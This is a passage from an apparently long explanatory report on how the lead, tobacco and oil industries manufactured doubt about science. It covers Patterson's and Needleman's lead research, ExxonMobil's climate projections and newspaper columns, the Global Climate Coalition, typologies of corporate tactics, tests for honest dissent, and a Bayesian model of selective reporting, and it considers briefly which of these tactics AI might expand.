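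American companies kept selling lead paint and marketed it to children. The National Lead Company's emblem was the Dutch Boy, a boy with a paintbrush, and in the 1920s the company published children's painting books in which he promoted lead paint. The medical reports did little to weaken Kehoe's position because most described children sick enough to be in hospital, and he had never denied that large doses were dangerous.

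### Patterson's clean laboratory

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in ancient minerals. Stray lead kept spoiling his measurements, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. He then realised that if lead was getting into his samples from everywhere, it was presumably getting into people too.

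To find out how much lead was natural, Patterson needed samples that industry had not contaminated. He and his colleagues eventually studied ancient mummies, tuna from deep in the Pacific and datable layers of Greenland ice. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. (Needleman and Gee put the figure from his work at about 600 times.) He estimated that the air had once held 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while city air by then held more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much.

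These figures undermined the first step of Kehoe's argument. Patterson wrote that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical, and that typical levels could still do harm. Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated with lead, and so were the chemicals and air in his laboratory. A study that compares heavily exposed people with slightly less exposed ones will understate the harm or miss it.

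Patterson's measurements showed that people carried far more lead than was natural. He went further and concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", according to Caltech, but his measurements could not establish that because they did not show what the lead did to people.

The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication, wrongly expecting readers to see the paper's faults for themselves. The two men testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee in June 1966, where Kehoe said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, but did not mention that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which could explain the fall. Patterson cited figures from a national monitoring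 network that showed a rise. When asked whether it made sense to distinguish natural from typical levels, he answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

In a 1992 letter to Needleman, more than two decades after the events, Patterson wrote that men from Ethyl had visited him and tried to "buy me out through research support". He recalled responding with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day shut the company down. By his account, the Public Health Service then declined to renew a long-standing contract with him, and he lost a large one with the American Petroleum Institute. He also wrote that some Caltech trustees asked the head of his department to dismiss him. The order of events doesn't prove that Ethyl was behind the lost contracts. Patterson kept his post and went on publishing. Geochemistry had given him a reputation and equipment that did not depend on Kehoe's field.

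It was easier to keep Patterson off a committee. In 1970 the EPA paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the effects of lead in the air. The academy's staff picked members from people they knew and trusted, and left out Patterson and three other experienced researchers who were worried about lead. A staff member told *Science* that two of the three might have disrupted the work. Kehoe and scientists from Ethyl and DuPont became consultants. One of the DuPont scientists, who had argued for years that the additive was harmless, drafted the section on it. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air raised the amount in people's blood, and Needleman describes how the industry celebrated it. Patterson got a seat on the academy's next lead committee, and its 1980 report included a chapter of his dissent.

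### Needleman's teeth

From 1970 the US government put significant money into research on lead and children. Needleman used some of it to study children who had no symptoms. Earlier researchers had mostly measured lead in blood, which reflects recent exposure. Needleman collected milk teeth, because lead builds up in them over years as it does in bone.

Needleman and his colleagues gathered teeth from more than 2,000 children. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children*, published in 1979, compared 58 children at the high end of the range of lead levels with 100 at the low end. According to The Pump Handle, the high group had at least 27 parts per million in their teeth and the low group less than 5.1. The high-lead children did worse on IQ, attention and language tests, and their teachers rated them worse on nine of 11 kinds of classroom behaviour. None of the 39 other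 factors the researchers examined, including the parents' IQ, could explain the differences in test scores.

The gap in IQ was about five points, which the industry dismissed as small. It may be small for one child, but it matters much more across a population. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if every score fell by five points, the share of children below 70 would roughly double, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%.

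In 1991 Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, two psychologists who had served as expert witnesses for the lead industry, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. They alleged that he had picked the children and the analyses that made lead look harmful, in effect a specification search. The accusation was serious, and the accusers' ties to the industry did not make it false. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) likened the proceedings to a witch trial.

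In 1992, a hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh, his employer, found no misconduct, and the federal Office of Research Integrity later cleared him too. Ernhart and Scarr did not accept these findings. *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, a rejoinder from their side, accused him of answering his investigators with "sarcasm and innuendoes". He reported having had "no original ideas" while the case was pending, according to Goodman in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*.

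The investigators cleared Needleman of cheating, but that did not show he was right about lead. Other researchers tested his findings by studying other children. In 2005 a pooled analysis of seven long-term studies found that children lost about six IQ points as the lead in their blood rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, a range that Kehoe had considered safe.

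## How did fossil-fuel companies contest climate science they had helped produce?

Lead companies controlled the research on lead by paying for almost all of it. Oil companies never had that control over climate science, because governments and universities funded most of it. But the oil companies employed good climate scientists of their own, so historians can compare what those scientists calculated with what the companies told the public.

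### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In the 1950s, a Californian foundation backed by oil and car companies helped pay for Charles Keeling's first measurements of carbon dioxide, according to documents that the researcher Rebecca John published through the news site DeSmog in January 2024. By July 1977, an Exxon scientist, James Black, was briefing the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect. An internal study from 1979 reported that, under "the most widely held theory", the current trend in fossil-fuel use would cause dramatic environmental effects before 2050.

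Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for graphs or tables of future temperature, and found 16 projections in 12 documents, reported between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

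The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They called it accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the gap between the predicted and observed trends. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) met this test, and 12 did when the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. The paper's top figure of 83% comes from counting each graph or table once, even if it showed several scenarios. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models of the period.

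A second measure, the skill score, compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast that temperatures won't change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-change forecast scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. The three projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored below zero.

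Some projections probably passed the accuracy test because they had wide margins of error. No one at Exxon could have known in 1982 that the forecasts would prove right. A company briefing that year found "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and expected none before 1995. So the study shows that Exxon knew about as much as everyone else in the field, not that it had secret proof. It also shows that every projection by the company's scientists ruled out zero human-caused warming.

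Exxon's chief executives continued to speak as if climate models were worthless. A graph in the company's 1982 briefing implied that the planet would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than with 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew the difference between those two levels because "the models simply are not that good".

### The newspaper columns

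For decades Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space opposite the *New York Times* editorials for advertisements that looked like opinion columns. Supran and Oreskes compared 36 of these advertisements, from 1989 to 2004, with the companies' internal documents and scientific papers. They sorted each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the scientific papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt.

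The figure for internal documents depends on when doubt counts as reasonable. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that warming was happening as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were causing it as reasonable until 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. Nearly all the internal documents are older than that. Without this allowance, 11 of the 18 contain both acknowledgment and doubt of human-caused warming, and only three contain acknowledgment alone. The allowance seems fair, since it holds the company to the scientific knowledge of the time. But it means the internal documents show scientists being careful in the 1980s, while the columns show a company expressing doubt in the late 1990s, when there was much less reason for it.

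One column from 2000, headed "Unsettled Science", used a graph of water temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it showed, called this "very misleading" because temperatures in one part of the Atlantic can't represent those of the whole planet.

Swarup (2020), ExxonMobil's vice-president for research, replied in the same journal with *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications'*, arguing that the study had conflated Exxon and Mobil. According to the summary of the objections in Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, most of the columns expressing doubt came from Mobil before the two companies merged in 1999, while the internal documents came from Exxon. Swarup also objected that the study covered only a tiny share of Mobil's columns, and that Greenpeace had picked them.

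The point about the two companies is sound, because a firm doesn't contradict itself when a competitor disagrees with it. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment*, answered with a 1983 report in which Mobil warned that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and flood many coastal cities, and that public concern might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel" use. Mobil therefore knew of the danger too, although it also stressed how uncertain the estimates were.

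To answer the complaint about sampling, Supran and Oreskes (2020) reviewed 1,448 advertisements for an *Addendum* to the original study. Of those published between 1989 and 2004, 39 took a position on whether people were warming the planet, and 28 of the 39 (72%) expressed doubt. The original sample had made the advertisements look somewhat more one-sided than they were, but the conclusion held. Some of the advertisements that expressed doubt appeared after the merger, under ExxonMobil's own name.

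Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review of the study without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for the review. Supran did two months of the original work on a salary from the Rockefeller Family Fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017). Both historians have since given expert help in climate lawsuits. These interests matter less because the columns are public and anyone can repeat the count.

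After the 2023 study, ExxonMobil told Scientific American that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that its understanding had developed along with everyone else's. That is true, and it is a good answer to the charge that the company hid its science. Supran and Oreskes instead criticize the company for telling newspaper readers something different from what its scientists were publishing.

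### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies also lobbied jointly through the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony had made warming a political issue. The sociologist Robert Brulle (2022) reconstructed the coalition's history in *Advocating inaction* from tax records, congressional testimony, press reports and interviews. Membership peaked at 79 in 1991. On average, electric utilities made up about 22% of the members, coal, steel and rail companies another 22%, and oil and gas companies only 15%, though the American Petroleum Institute represented all the large oil firms.

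From the start, the coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that poorer countries would have to cut theirs too. The argument about uncertainty became harder to make in December 1995, when the UN panel reported "a discernible human influence on global climate" and the coalition's own scientists advised it that nearly all the arguments of the best-known sceptics were false.

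The coalition nevertheless joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the panel's finding. Critics accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons and of evading peer review. Exxon's leading climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had contributed to the same chapter, and Exxon later listed the chapter among its own publications. The panel's chairman defended Santer, governments endorsed the report, and a panel official called the attack "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years.

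The coalition did better in the US Senate. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997. The coalition and several trade associations then launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Governments adopted the protocol that December, and the United States signed it in November 1998 but never ratified it.

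Brulle said in Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* that the coalition "achieved enormous success". Notes for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition support this, since White House staff credited its "input" as part of the reason President Bush had rejected Kyoto. Officials have reason to flatter their allies, though, and the unanimous Senate vote suggests that many senators needed little persuading. The advertisements can't explain the vote, because they began two months after it. After the vote, most coalition members saw no need to pay for another campaign.

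The coalition's spending also understates the cost of the campaign. Its tax filings, which begin in 1994, show total spending of $8.3 million. A separate organisation ran the 1997 advertisements, which cost more than that.

### A definition of victory

In April 1998 a dozen people from companies, trade associations and campaign groups drafted a plan to stop the Kyoto treaty, and the plan soon leaked. The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998) said that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues", which made opponents of the treaty look selfish. A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" had suggested that raising doubts about the science would work better. 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that some scientists doubted that people were causing long-term climate change.

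The plan listed several conditions under a heading that began "Victory Will Be Achieved When", and none of them required new findings about the climate. Average citizens would recognise "uncertainties in climate science" as part of the conventional wisdom. News coverage would treat dissenting views as valid, and people who promoted the treaty on the basis of existing science would seem "out of touch with reality".

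The draft plan proposed recruiting and training five independent scientists without a long history in the climate debate, presumably because reporters were already too familiar with the regular sceptics. It budgeted $600,000 for work with the media, $300,000 for reaching politicians and teachers, and $5 million over at least two years for a "data center" that would offer journalists and Congress an alternative to the UN panel. Progress would be measured by counting sceptical news stories, talk-show appearances and letters to Congress. The draft named only potential funders, so it is good evidence of what its authors wanted but not of what anyone paid for.

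The confusion the companies hoped for still exists. *Foundations of climate change denial*, a November 2025 paper, cites a recent poll in which a quarter of Americans believed that scientists disagreed a lot about whether the planet was warming. A poll can't show how much of that belief came from industry campaigns.

### The money behind the think tanks

The plan proposed that conservative policy institutes, such as the Marshall Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, distribute the funds. Such institutes were already the main publishers of environmental scepticism. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a 2024 review, cites a count of 141 sceptical books published between 1972 and 2005, 130 of which had links to conservative think tanks.

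Brulle's earlier study, *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), is the usual source for how much money was involved. It used tax records to add up the income of 91 organisations that opposed action on climate change, and found just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That figure is the organisations' total income, and many of them also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so it is wrong to quote it, as people often do, as the cost of climate denial. Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year to foundations, and even that was not all for work on climate. According to *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?*, an update in 2021 put the movement's funding at about $36 million a year for 2003 to 2018. The two largest sources were donor-advised funds, which can pass on money without naming the original donor. Direct gifts from companies are also missing from foundation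 records.

Justin Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) used software to sort 40,785 texts by theme, all produced by 164 such organisations between 1993 and 2013. Groups funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were more likely to have written polarising texts, and they emphasised different themes from the rest. This correlation doesn't show whether the funders changed what the groups wrote or picked groups that already agreed with them. Farrell also didn't measure whether the texts changed readers' minds. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to link funding to particular arguments, but gaps in the funding data left it with only 14 observations.

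Internal documents can sometimes answer questions that such statistics cannot. In November 2025 the *Guardian* and DeSmog reported on letters and copies of cheques showing that Exxon had paid the Atlas Network, an alliance of free-market think tanks, to spread doubt about climate change in Latin America and weaken support there for a UN treaty.

A sceptic connected to such a group may still be sincere. In *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, the NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson objected that people assume dissenting scientists have "been bought off by the oil industry", which she said is "not always true".

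### From denial to delay

ExxonMobil's columns changed after about 2004. Fifteen of the later ones acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 of those did so only by implication, usually while discussing energy efficiency or new technology. Thirteen used the word "risk", which let the company sound concerned without saying that warming was already happening or what was causing it. A 2007 column gave "industry, consumers and policymakers" a role in dealing with those risks. In a further 2021 study, Supran and Oreskes found that the company's columns often presented emissions as the result of consumers' demand for energy, which shifted responsibility from the company to its customers.

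This was a change of emphasis, because the industry had argued for delay for as long as it had denied the science. In its first cost study, published in July 1989, within weeks of its founding, the Global Climate Coalition warned that cutting emissions by 20% would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. By 1991 the coalition was recommending voluntary action and new technology instead of binding limits. Public denial also continued for years after the columns softened, and Tillerson was still questioning the main causes of climate change in 2013.

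The historian Benjamin Franta has traced how the industry's economic consultants, above all at Charles River Associates, produced such cost estimates from the early 1990s. A 1998 study for the coalition estimated that Kyoto would cost a family of four $2,700. Another estimate that year put the national cost as high as $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, who wrote several of the coalition's studies, later told Franta that they had deliberately not examined the costs of failing to act.

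A study of costs alone can be honest and useful if readers know that it leaves out the benefits. But the coalition presented its studies as reasons to reject the policy, and costs alone can't justify rejecting it. These arguments were also harder to disprove than the claim that the planet isn't warming. Scientists can check that claim against temperature records, but nobody can observe what a treaty would have cost if the Senate had ratified it.

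Newer documents suggest that the later promises were often insincere. In April 2024, Democratic staff of two congressional committees published company documents from a nearly three-year investigation. The staff concluded that the industry had moved from explicit denial to "doublespeak", publicly supporting climate goals that its executives privately resisted. They chose which documents to quote and had a political interest in the result, so the documents are better evidence than the staff's summary.

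### How much came from tobacco?

Some people worked in both the tobacco and climate campaigns. Steve Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, Philip Morris's front group, helped write the 1998 plan. Frederick Seitz, who attacked Santer's chapter in the *Wall Street Journal*, had earlier run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. The petroleum institute's attempt to hire the Tobacco Institute's president shows that it valued such experience.

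Other similarities are weaker evidence that the oil industry borrowed from tobacco. Both industries stressed uncertainty, called for more research and pointed to consumers' choices, but a company with a harmful product could think of these arguments without help. Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* found that the American Petroleum Institute was already spreading misleading claims about the climate in 1980. The coalition's main publicist, E. Bruce Harrison, had learned his trade in the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. The evidence shows that oil companies borrowed people and at least one front group from the tobacco industry, but not that they needed to learn the method from it.

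## Which tactics recur, and what did each one depend on?

Oil companies, whether or not they learned from cigarette makers, used many of the same tactics, as did makers of sugar, alcohol and pesticides. Several research teams have sorted these tactics into lists that help people recognise a campaign. But the lists mostly leave out what limited each tactic, which matters most for judging what AI could change.

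### Five ways to shape science

The most detailed list of tactics is the Science for Profit typology. Legg and colleagues built it from 68 publications on eight industries: tobacco, alcohol, food and drink, gambling, fossil fuels, mining, medicines and chemicals. They coded the publications line by line and found 64 tactics, which they grouped into 19 middle-level strategies and five broad ones.

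One broad strategy is to skew research by controlling what scientists study and publish. A single trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal, for example, appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a doctor searching the literature could have mistaken it for six trials.

Companies also try to change how people interpret independent research. After a study linked beryllium, a metal used in some weapons, to lung cancer, industry-funded scientists re-analysed the data with different parameters, and the increase in cancer was "no longer statistically significant". A real effect can miss the threshold for significance, so this result didn't show that beryllium is safe, but the industry used it to counter independent evidence of harm.

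Companies spread favourable messages by recruiting people the public trusts. The chemical industry hired Hill & Knowlton, the cigarette makers' old public-relations firm, to run a campaign about dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. The firm trained scientists to present the industry's case and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months.

Some companies go further and try to change the rules for how officials use evidence. British American Tobacco worked with chemical and fossil-fuel companies to promote the European Union's "Better Regulation" reforms, which made officials estimate what a proposed rule would cost businesses and consult the affected companies early. British American Tobacco backed these requirements because it expected them to make health policies harder to pass, though both can also improve a rule.

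The last broad strategy is to manufacture trust, either by advertising a company's links to respected institutions or by hiding its role. ExxonMobil contributed to a $225 million climate and energy project at Stanford University, then advertised its relationship with the "best minds". British American Tobacco used a think tank to conceal its part in the European reforms.

Legg and colleagues' chart shows four of the five strategies in all eight industries. The exception is changing the rules of evidence, which they documented in only five. (Their text gives that figure for manufacturing trust, apparently by mistake.)

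### A list of 28 tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases in more detail: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the weedkiller maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its circle of climate sceptics. They identified 28 tactics, of which five appeared in every case:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people
- misrepresenting data
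- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government and laws

The two lists cover much of the same behaviour but divide it differently. Legg and colleagues sorted tactics by the company's goal, while Goldberg and Vandenberg sorted them by method and included tricks of argument, such as attacking a claim nobody had made. They also considered the audience. Criticism of a study's design targets scientists, who can follow it, while appeals to the mass media target the public. Using reputable supporters, misrepresenting data and exaggerating can work on scientists, officials, courts and the public.

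### Tactics aimed at policy

A company can also block a rule without changing anyone's view of the science. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023) combines 11 earlier frameworks into a typology of how the tobacco, alcohol, processed-food and gambling industries influence policy. Only one of its six kinds of action, shaping evidence to manufacture doubt, is mainly about science. The others are gaining access to policymakers, using the law to obstruct policies, manufacturing public support, taking over public-health work, and managing reputations.

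Several of these actions have no close equivalent in the lists about science. A company can press a national government to pass a weak law that prevents cities from passing stronger ones. It can sue one country over a policy, with little hope of winning, to make other countries hesitate to adopt it. It can also adopt a voluntary code so that regulation looks unnecessary.

The typology separately covers the arguments that go with these actions. Companies present themselves as responsible partners, blame the harm on a minority of irresponsible customers and recommend education. They call any rule that applies to everyone excessive and ruinous for the economy.

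Other researchers have since applied the typology to new cases. *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries' Corporate Political Activity Research* used it to study five Portuguese alcohol trade associations, and *Stop, don't touch, run away!* used it to study children's gun-safety programmes funded by the firearm industry. Both teams began with the typology's categories, so a good fit would be only weak evidence that they are the right ones. Users of earlier versions complained that one action often fitted several categories.

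### What each tactic needed

An older theory comes closer to explaining what limits a campaign. According to *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, the management scholars Hillman and Hitt treated lobbying as an exchange, in which companies offer policymakers information, money or organised supporters in return for influence. The next question is what a company needs to make such an offer.

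According to Goldberg and Vandenberg, the tactics depended mainly on money, which paid for experts, ghostwriters, conferences and publicity. An independent scientist's support is much harder to buy than advertising space, which a company can buy openly at a known price. Paying the scientist ends the independence, so the company also has to keep the payment secret. Money can be unnecessary when people already have influence. The Marshall Institute's physicists were already influential in Washington, and cabinet members praised their report blaming the sun for global warming, although it left out the data that contradicted it.

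Expert labour is easier to hire. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace-safety agency, describes "product defense firms" that produce such work for many industries, according to the Lown Institute's *How bad science sows doubt*. In 2012 the British government consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, which would remove logos and colours from the packs, and four tobacco companies responded with 1,521 pages. In *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (2014), Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues analysed 105 of those pages. The analysis took an experienced researcher 26 working days, or about four pages a day. At that rate, half of the companies' pages would have taken eight and a half months.

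The companies also had to show that their experts deserved attention. In one of the 12 expert reports that Japan Tobacco International submitted, the author's CV filled 61 of the 98 pages. Philip Morris sought the same authority less visibly. It commissioned a review that played down the link between second-hand smoke and sudden infant death, and a respected journal published it in 2001, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry pays scientists to challenge secondhand smoke's link to infant death* (2005).

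An industry can pay experts for their work or for the use of their names. The Associated Press' *Tobacco industry paid thousands to scientists to criticize EPA report* describes how the industry paid 13 scientists more than $156,000 for letters and manuscripts attacking the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke. Industry lawyers edited some of the letters, and there is some evidence that they wrote others for the scientists to sign. If so, the industry was paying for little more than the scientists' signatures on those letters.

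The table gives the input that seems to have limited each tactic most. Many tactics needed more than one.

| Tactic | Scarce input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of unwelcome studies | Expert labour | A consultant charged $225 an hour to answer Glantz's paper on second-hand smoke |
| Re-analysis of other scientists' data | Expert labour, once the company has the data | Industry-funded scientists changed the parameters of the beryllium study |
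| Long technical responses to a consultation | Expert labour | Tobacco companies sent 1,521 pages on plain packaging |
| Reviews, letters and testimony from respected scientists | Credentials | Philip Morris commissioned the review on infant death |
| Sponsored research | Money | The Council for Tobacco Research spent at least $14.6 million on lawyers' "special projects" |
| Advertising | Money | The Global Climate Coalition and its allies spent $13 million opposing the Kyoto Protocol |
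| Front groups that pose as citizens' movements | Apparent numbers | Philip Morris gave the American Smokers Alliance 10,000 names |
| Mass letters and comments | Apparent numbers | The 130/10 Club asked newspaper readers to post its advertisement to Congress |
| Lobbying and seats on committees | Access | Two lead-industry employees helped to set national standards for toxic dusts |
| Hidden funding and ghostwriting | Secrecy | Peter Lee was the only listed author of a study that tobacco lawyers managed |
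| Suppression of unwelcome results | Secrecy | Philip Morris closed the laboratory that studied nicotine addiction in rats |

The table suggests that AI will expand a tactic only where it supplies that tactic's scarce input. This test is an inference from the documents and does not appear in any of the three typologies. Deciding which input is scarce for each tactic also took judgement.

Suppose a company wants letters signed by professors. Each letter takes 20 hours to write, and five professors will each sign two. Software that writes a letter in a minute would save almost 200 hours, but the company would still get only ten letters. If the company needed only unsigned criticism, the software could produce far more of it.

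The test needs two qualifications. First, money saved on one input can buy another, so a company that spends less on writing can spend more on lobbyists. The saving would matter little to a company as rich as Philip Morris, but it might let a small trade group afford a campaign for the first time. Second, some tactics work by using up a scarce resource on the other side, such as officials' reading time. The volume of material probably delayed the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke in this way, and software that helped officials read faster would reduce that advantage.

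### What the lists leave out

All three typologies record which tactics companies used, but none measures whether they worked. In the 1990s, for example, the tobacco industry tried and failed to make European rules for judging evidence require a doubling of risk. In the United States, Philip Morris got the Information Quality Act passed. Legg and colleagues list both efforts under the same strategy.

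The British plain-packaging campaign falls somewhere in between. The government postponed its decision in 2013, citing doubts about the evidence, and ordered an independent review a few months later. Ulucanlar and colleagues thought the companies had probably had some success at first, but could not tell how officials had used the submissions.

A tactic can be common without being effective, so Goldberg and Vandenberg are wrong to infer that the five tactics found in all their cases are the most effective ones. Companies may all exaggerate because they lose nothing by it. The researchers also chose cases that were well documented and had done great damage, so they had no failed campaigns for comparison. Nor did they check how often honest organisations use the same tactics. Charities also recruit famous supporters and lobby governments, so a tactic that appears in every known campaign may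 still do little to distinguish those campaigns from honest ones.

A list of tactics can omit even well-studied ones. Goldberg and Vandenberg's table records attacks on opponents for Syngenta and the Marshall Institute but not for tobacco, although the tobacco industry's papers describe its long campaign against Glantz. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that they may have overlooked some evidence.

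Counts of tactics are also a poor guide to how common such campaigns are. Legg and colleagues looked for publications that would add something new, rather than a representative sample. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Disinformation Playbook*, which reduces the tactics to five "plays", says only a small minority of companies use them.

### How honest criticism differs

Honest scientists also attack study designs, question causal claims and ask for raw data. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that even people with strong evidence sometimes exaggerate. An official therefore can't identify manufactured doubt from the type of criticism alone.

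A critic's funding is worth checking, but it doesn't show whether the criticism is sincere. The Tobacco Institute paid the statistician Nathan Mantel $10,000 for a letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1993, and a small note under the letter disclosed the institute's support. Mantel told a newspaper that he had never been hired by the industry and wrote only when a published study was "unsuitable". The first claim is hard to reconcile with his bills to Philip Morris, but the second may still be true. A critic can sincerely believe a criticism that a sponsor pays for to make a small disagreement look large, so an honest letter can still be part of a campaign to manufacture doubt.

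Philosophers have tried to identify harmful dissent without having to judge motives. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed four conditions that are together enough to condemn it:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks accepted scientific standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
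- The risks to producers and to the public fall mostly on different people.

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann objected that these conditions miss clear cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, work against the interests of drug companies. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that skewed science and effective publicity are what is essential.

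In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller replaces the conditions about producers with two broader ones: the dissent must come from a politically legitimate process and distribute the risks of error fairly. Both are reasonable, but they give an official little help in a dispute because Miller doesn't specify which processes are legitimate or which distributions are fair.

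Miller's third condition is that critics must not set a standard of evidence that they know is likely to rule out certain results in advance. In one experiment on genetically modified corn, almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the industry's researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybirds.

The tobacco companies' case against plain packaging did not meet this condition either. They demanded evidence that plain packs changed how people actually smoked, but nobody could collect that evidence until a country introduced the packs. Australia was about to do so, but the companies argued in advance that its results might not apply elsewhere. One of their experts proposed a trial that would assign whole cities to plain or branded packs for a long period, although people could buy cigarettes in another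 city.

The submissions had other faults that a reader could check. They dismissed studies for relying on self-reported data, but cited similar studies when the results supported their case. Their experts reviewed 23 studies that supported plain packaging and judged all of them unreliable. British American Tobacco quoted US regulators as saying that the estimated effect of picture warnings was "not statistically distinguishable from zero". It left out the first half of the sentence, where the regulators said that both estimation methods indicated that the warnings would reduce smoking.

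The companies had one better argument, made by an expert who wrote that consistent results mean little if every study has the same flaw. That is correct, and Clair Patterson had made a similar point about studies of lead. But it applies only if the studies share a flaw, and the research on plain packs included surveys, focus groups, eye-tracking and auctions with real money, which are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

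Ulucanlar and colleagues suggest four warning signs: who paid for the criticism, whether it is aimed at officials instead of scientists, whether the critic comes from another field, and whether the aim is to improve knowledge or to stop a policy. These signs help in deciding which criticism to check first, but criticism that fits them can still be correct, as Patterson's was even though he was an outsider to medicine.

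The content of the criticism is better evidence. An honest critic applies the same standard to convenient and inconvenient studies, quotes them fairly, considers the evidence as a whole and can say what result would settle the question. An official can check all of this without the sponsor's files, although it takes expert time. Only the files are likely to show how the sponsor chose its critics and what it did with answers it didn't like.

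## Why does selective evidence mislead careful people, and how much delay did it cause?

An official who checked each claim against its source would have caught many of the faults in the case against plain packaging. That check fails when a campaign selects only from sound studies by honest scientists. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modeled such a campaign mathematically in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In many of their simulations, policymakers who weighed every result by the rules of probability became nearly certain of a falsehood, while the scientists settled on the truth.

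### How true results can mislead

The model has two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone in the model knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, at a rate of 0.5 + e, but they know only that its rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, the scientists who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing new. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. They multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by how many times more likely the results would be if it were better than if it were worse.

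Policymakers run no tests. They start sceptical, with confidence below 50%, and use Bayes' rule to update on the results that reach them. Some results come directly from the scientists they listen to. Others come from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked. The propagandist does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

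Suppose the true success rate is 0.55 and each study has ten patients. About half of the studies will find more successes than failures, 23% will find five of each, and the other 26% will find more failures than successes by chance. In a study with four successes and six failures, the successes cancel four of the failures, leaving two. A failure has a probability of 0.45 if the new treatment is better and 0.55 if it is worse, so a reader considering this study alone should multiply the odds that the treatment is better by (0.45/0.55)², or about 0.67.

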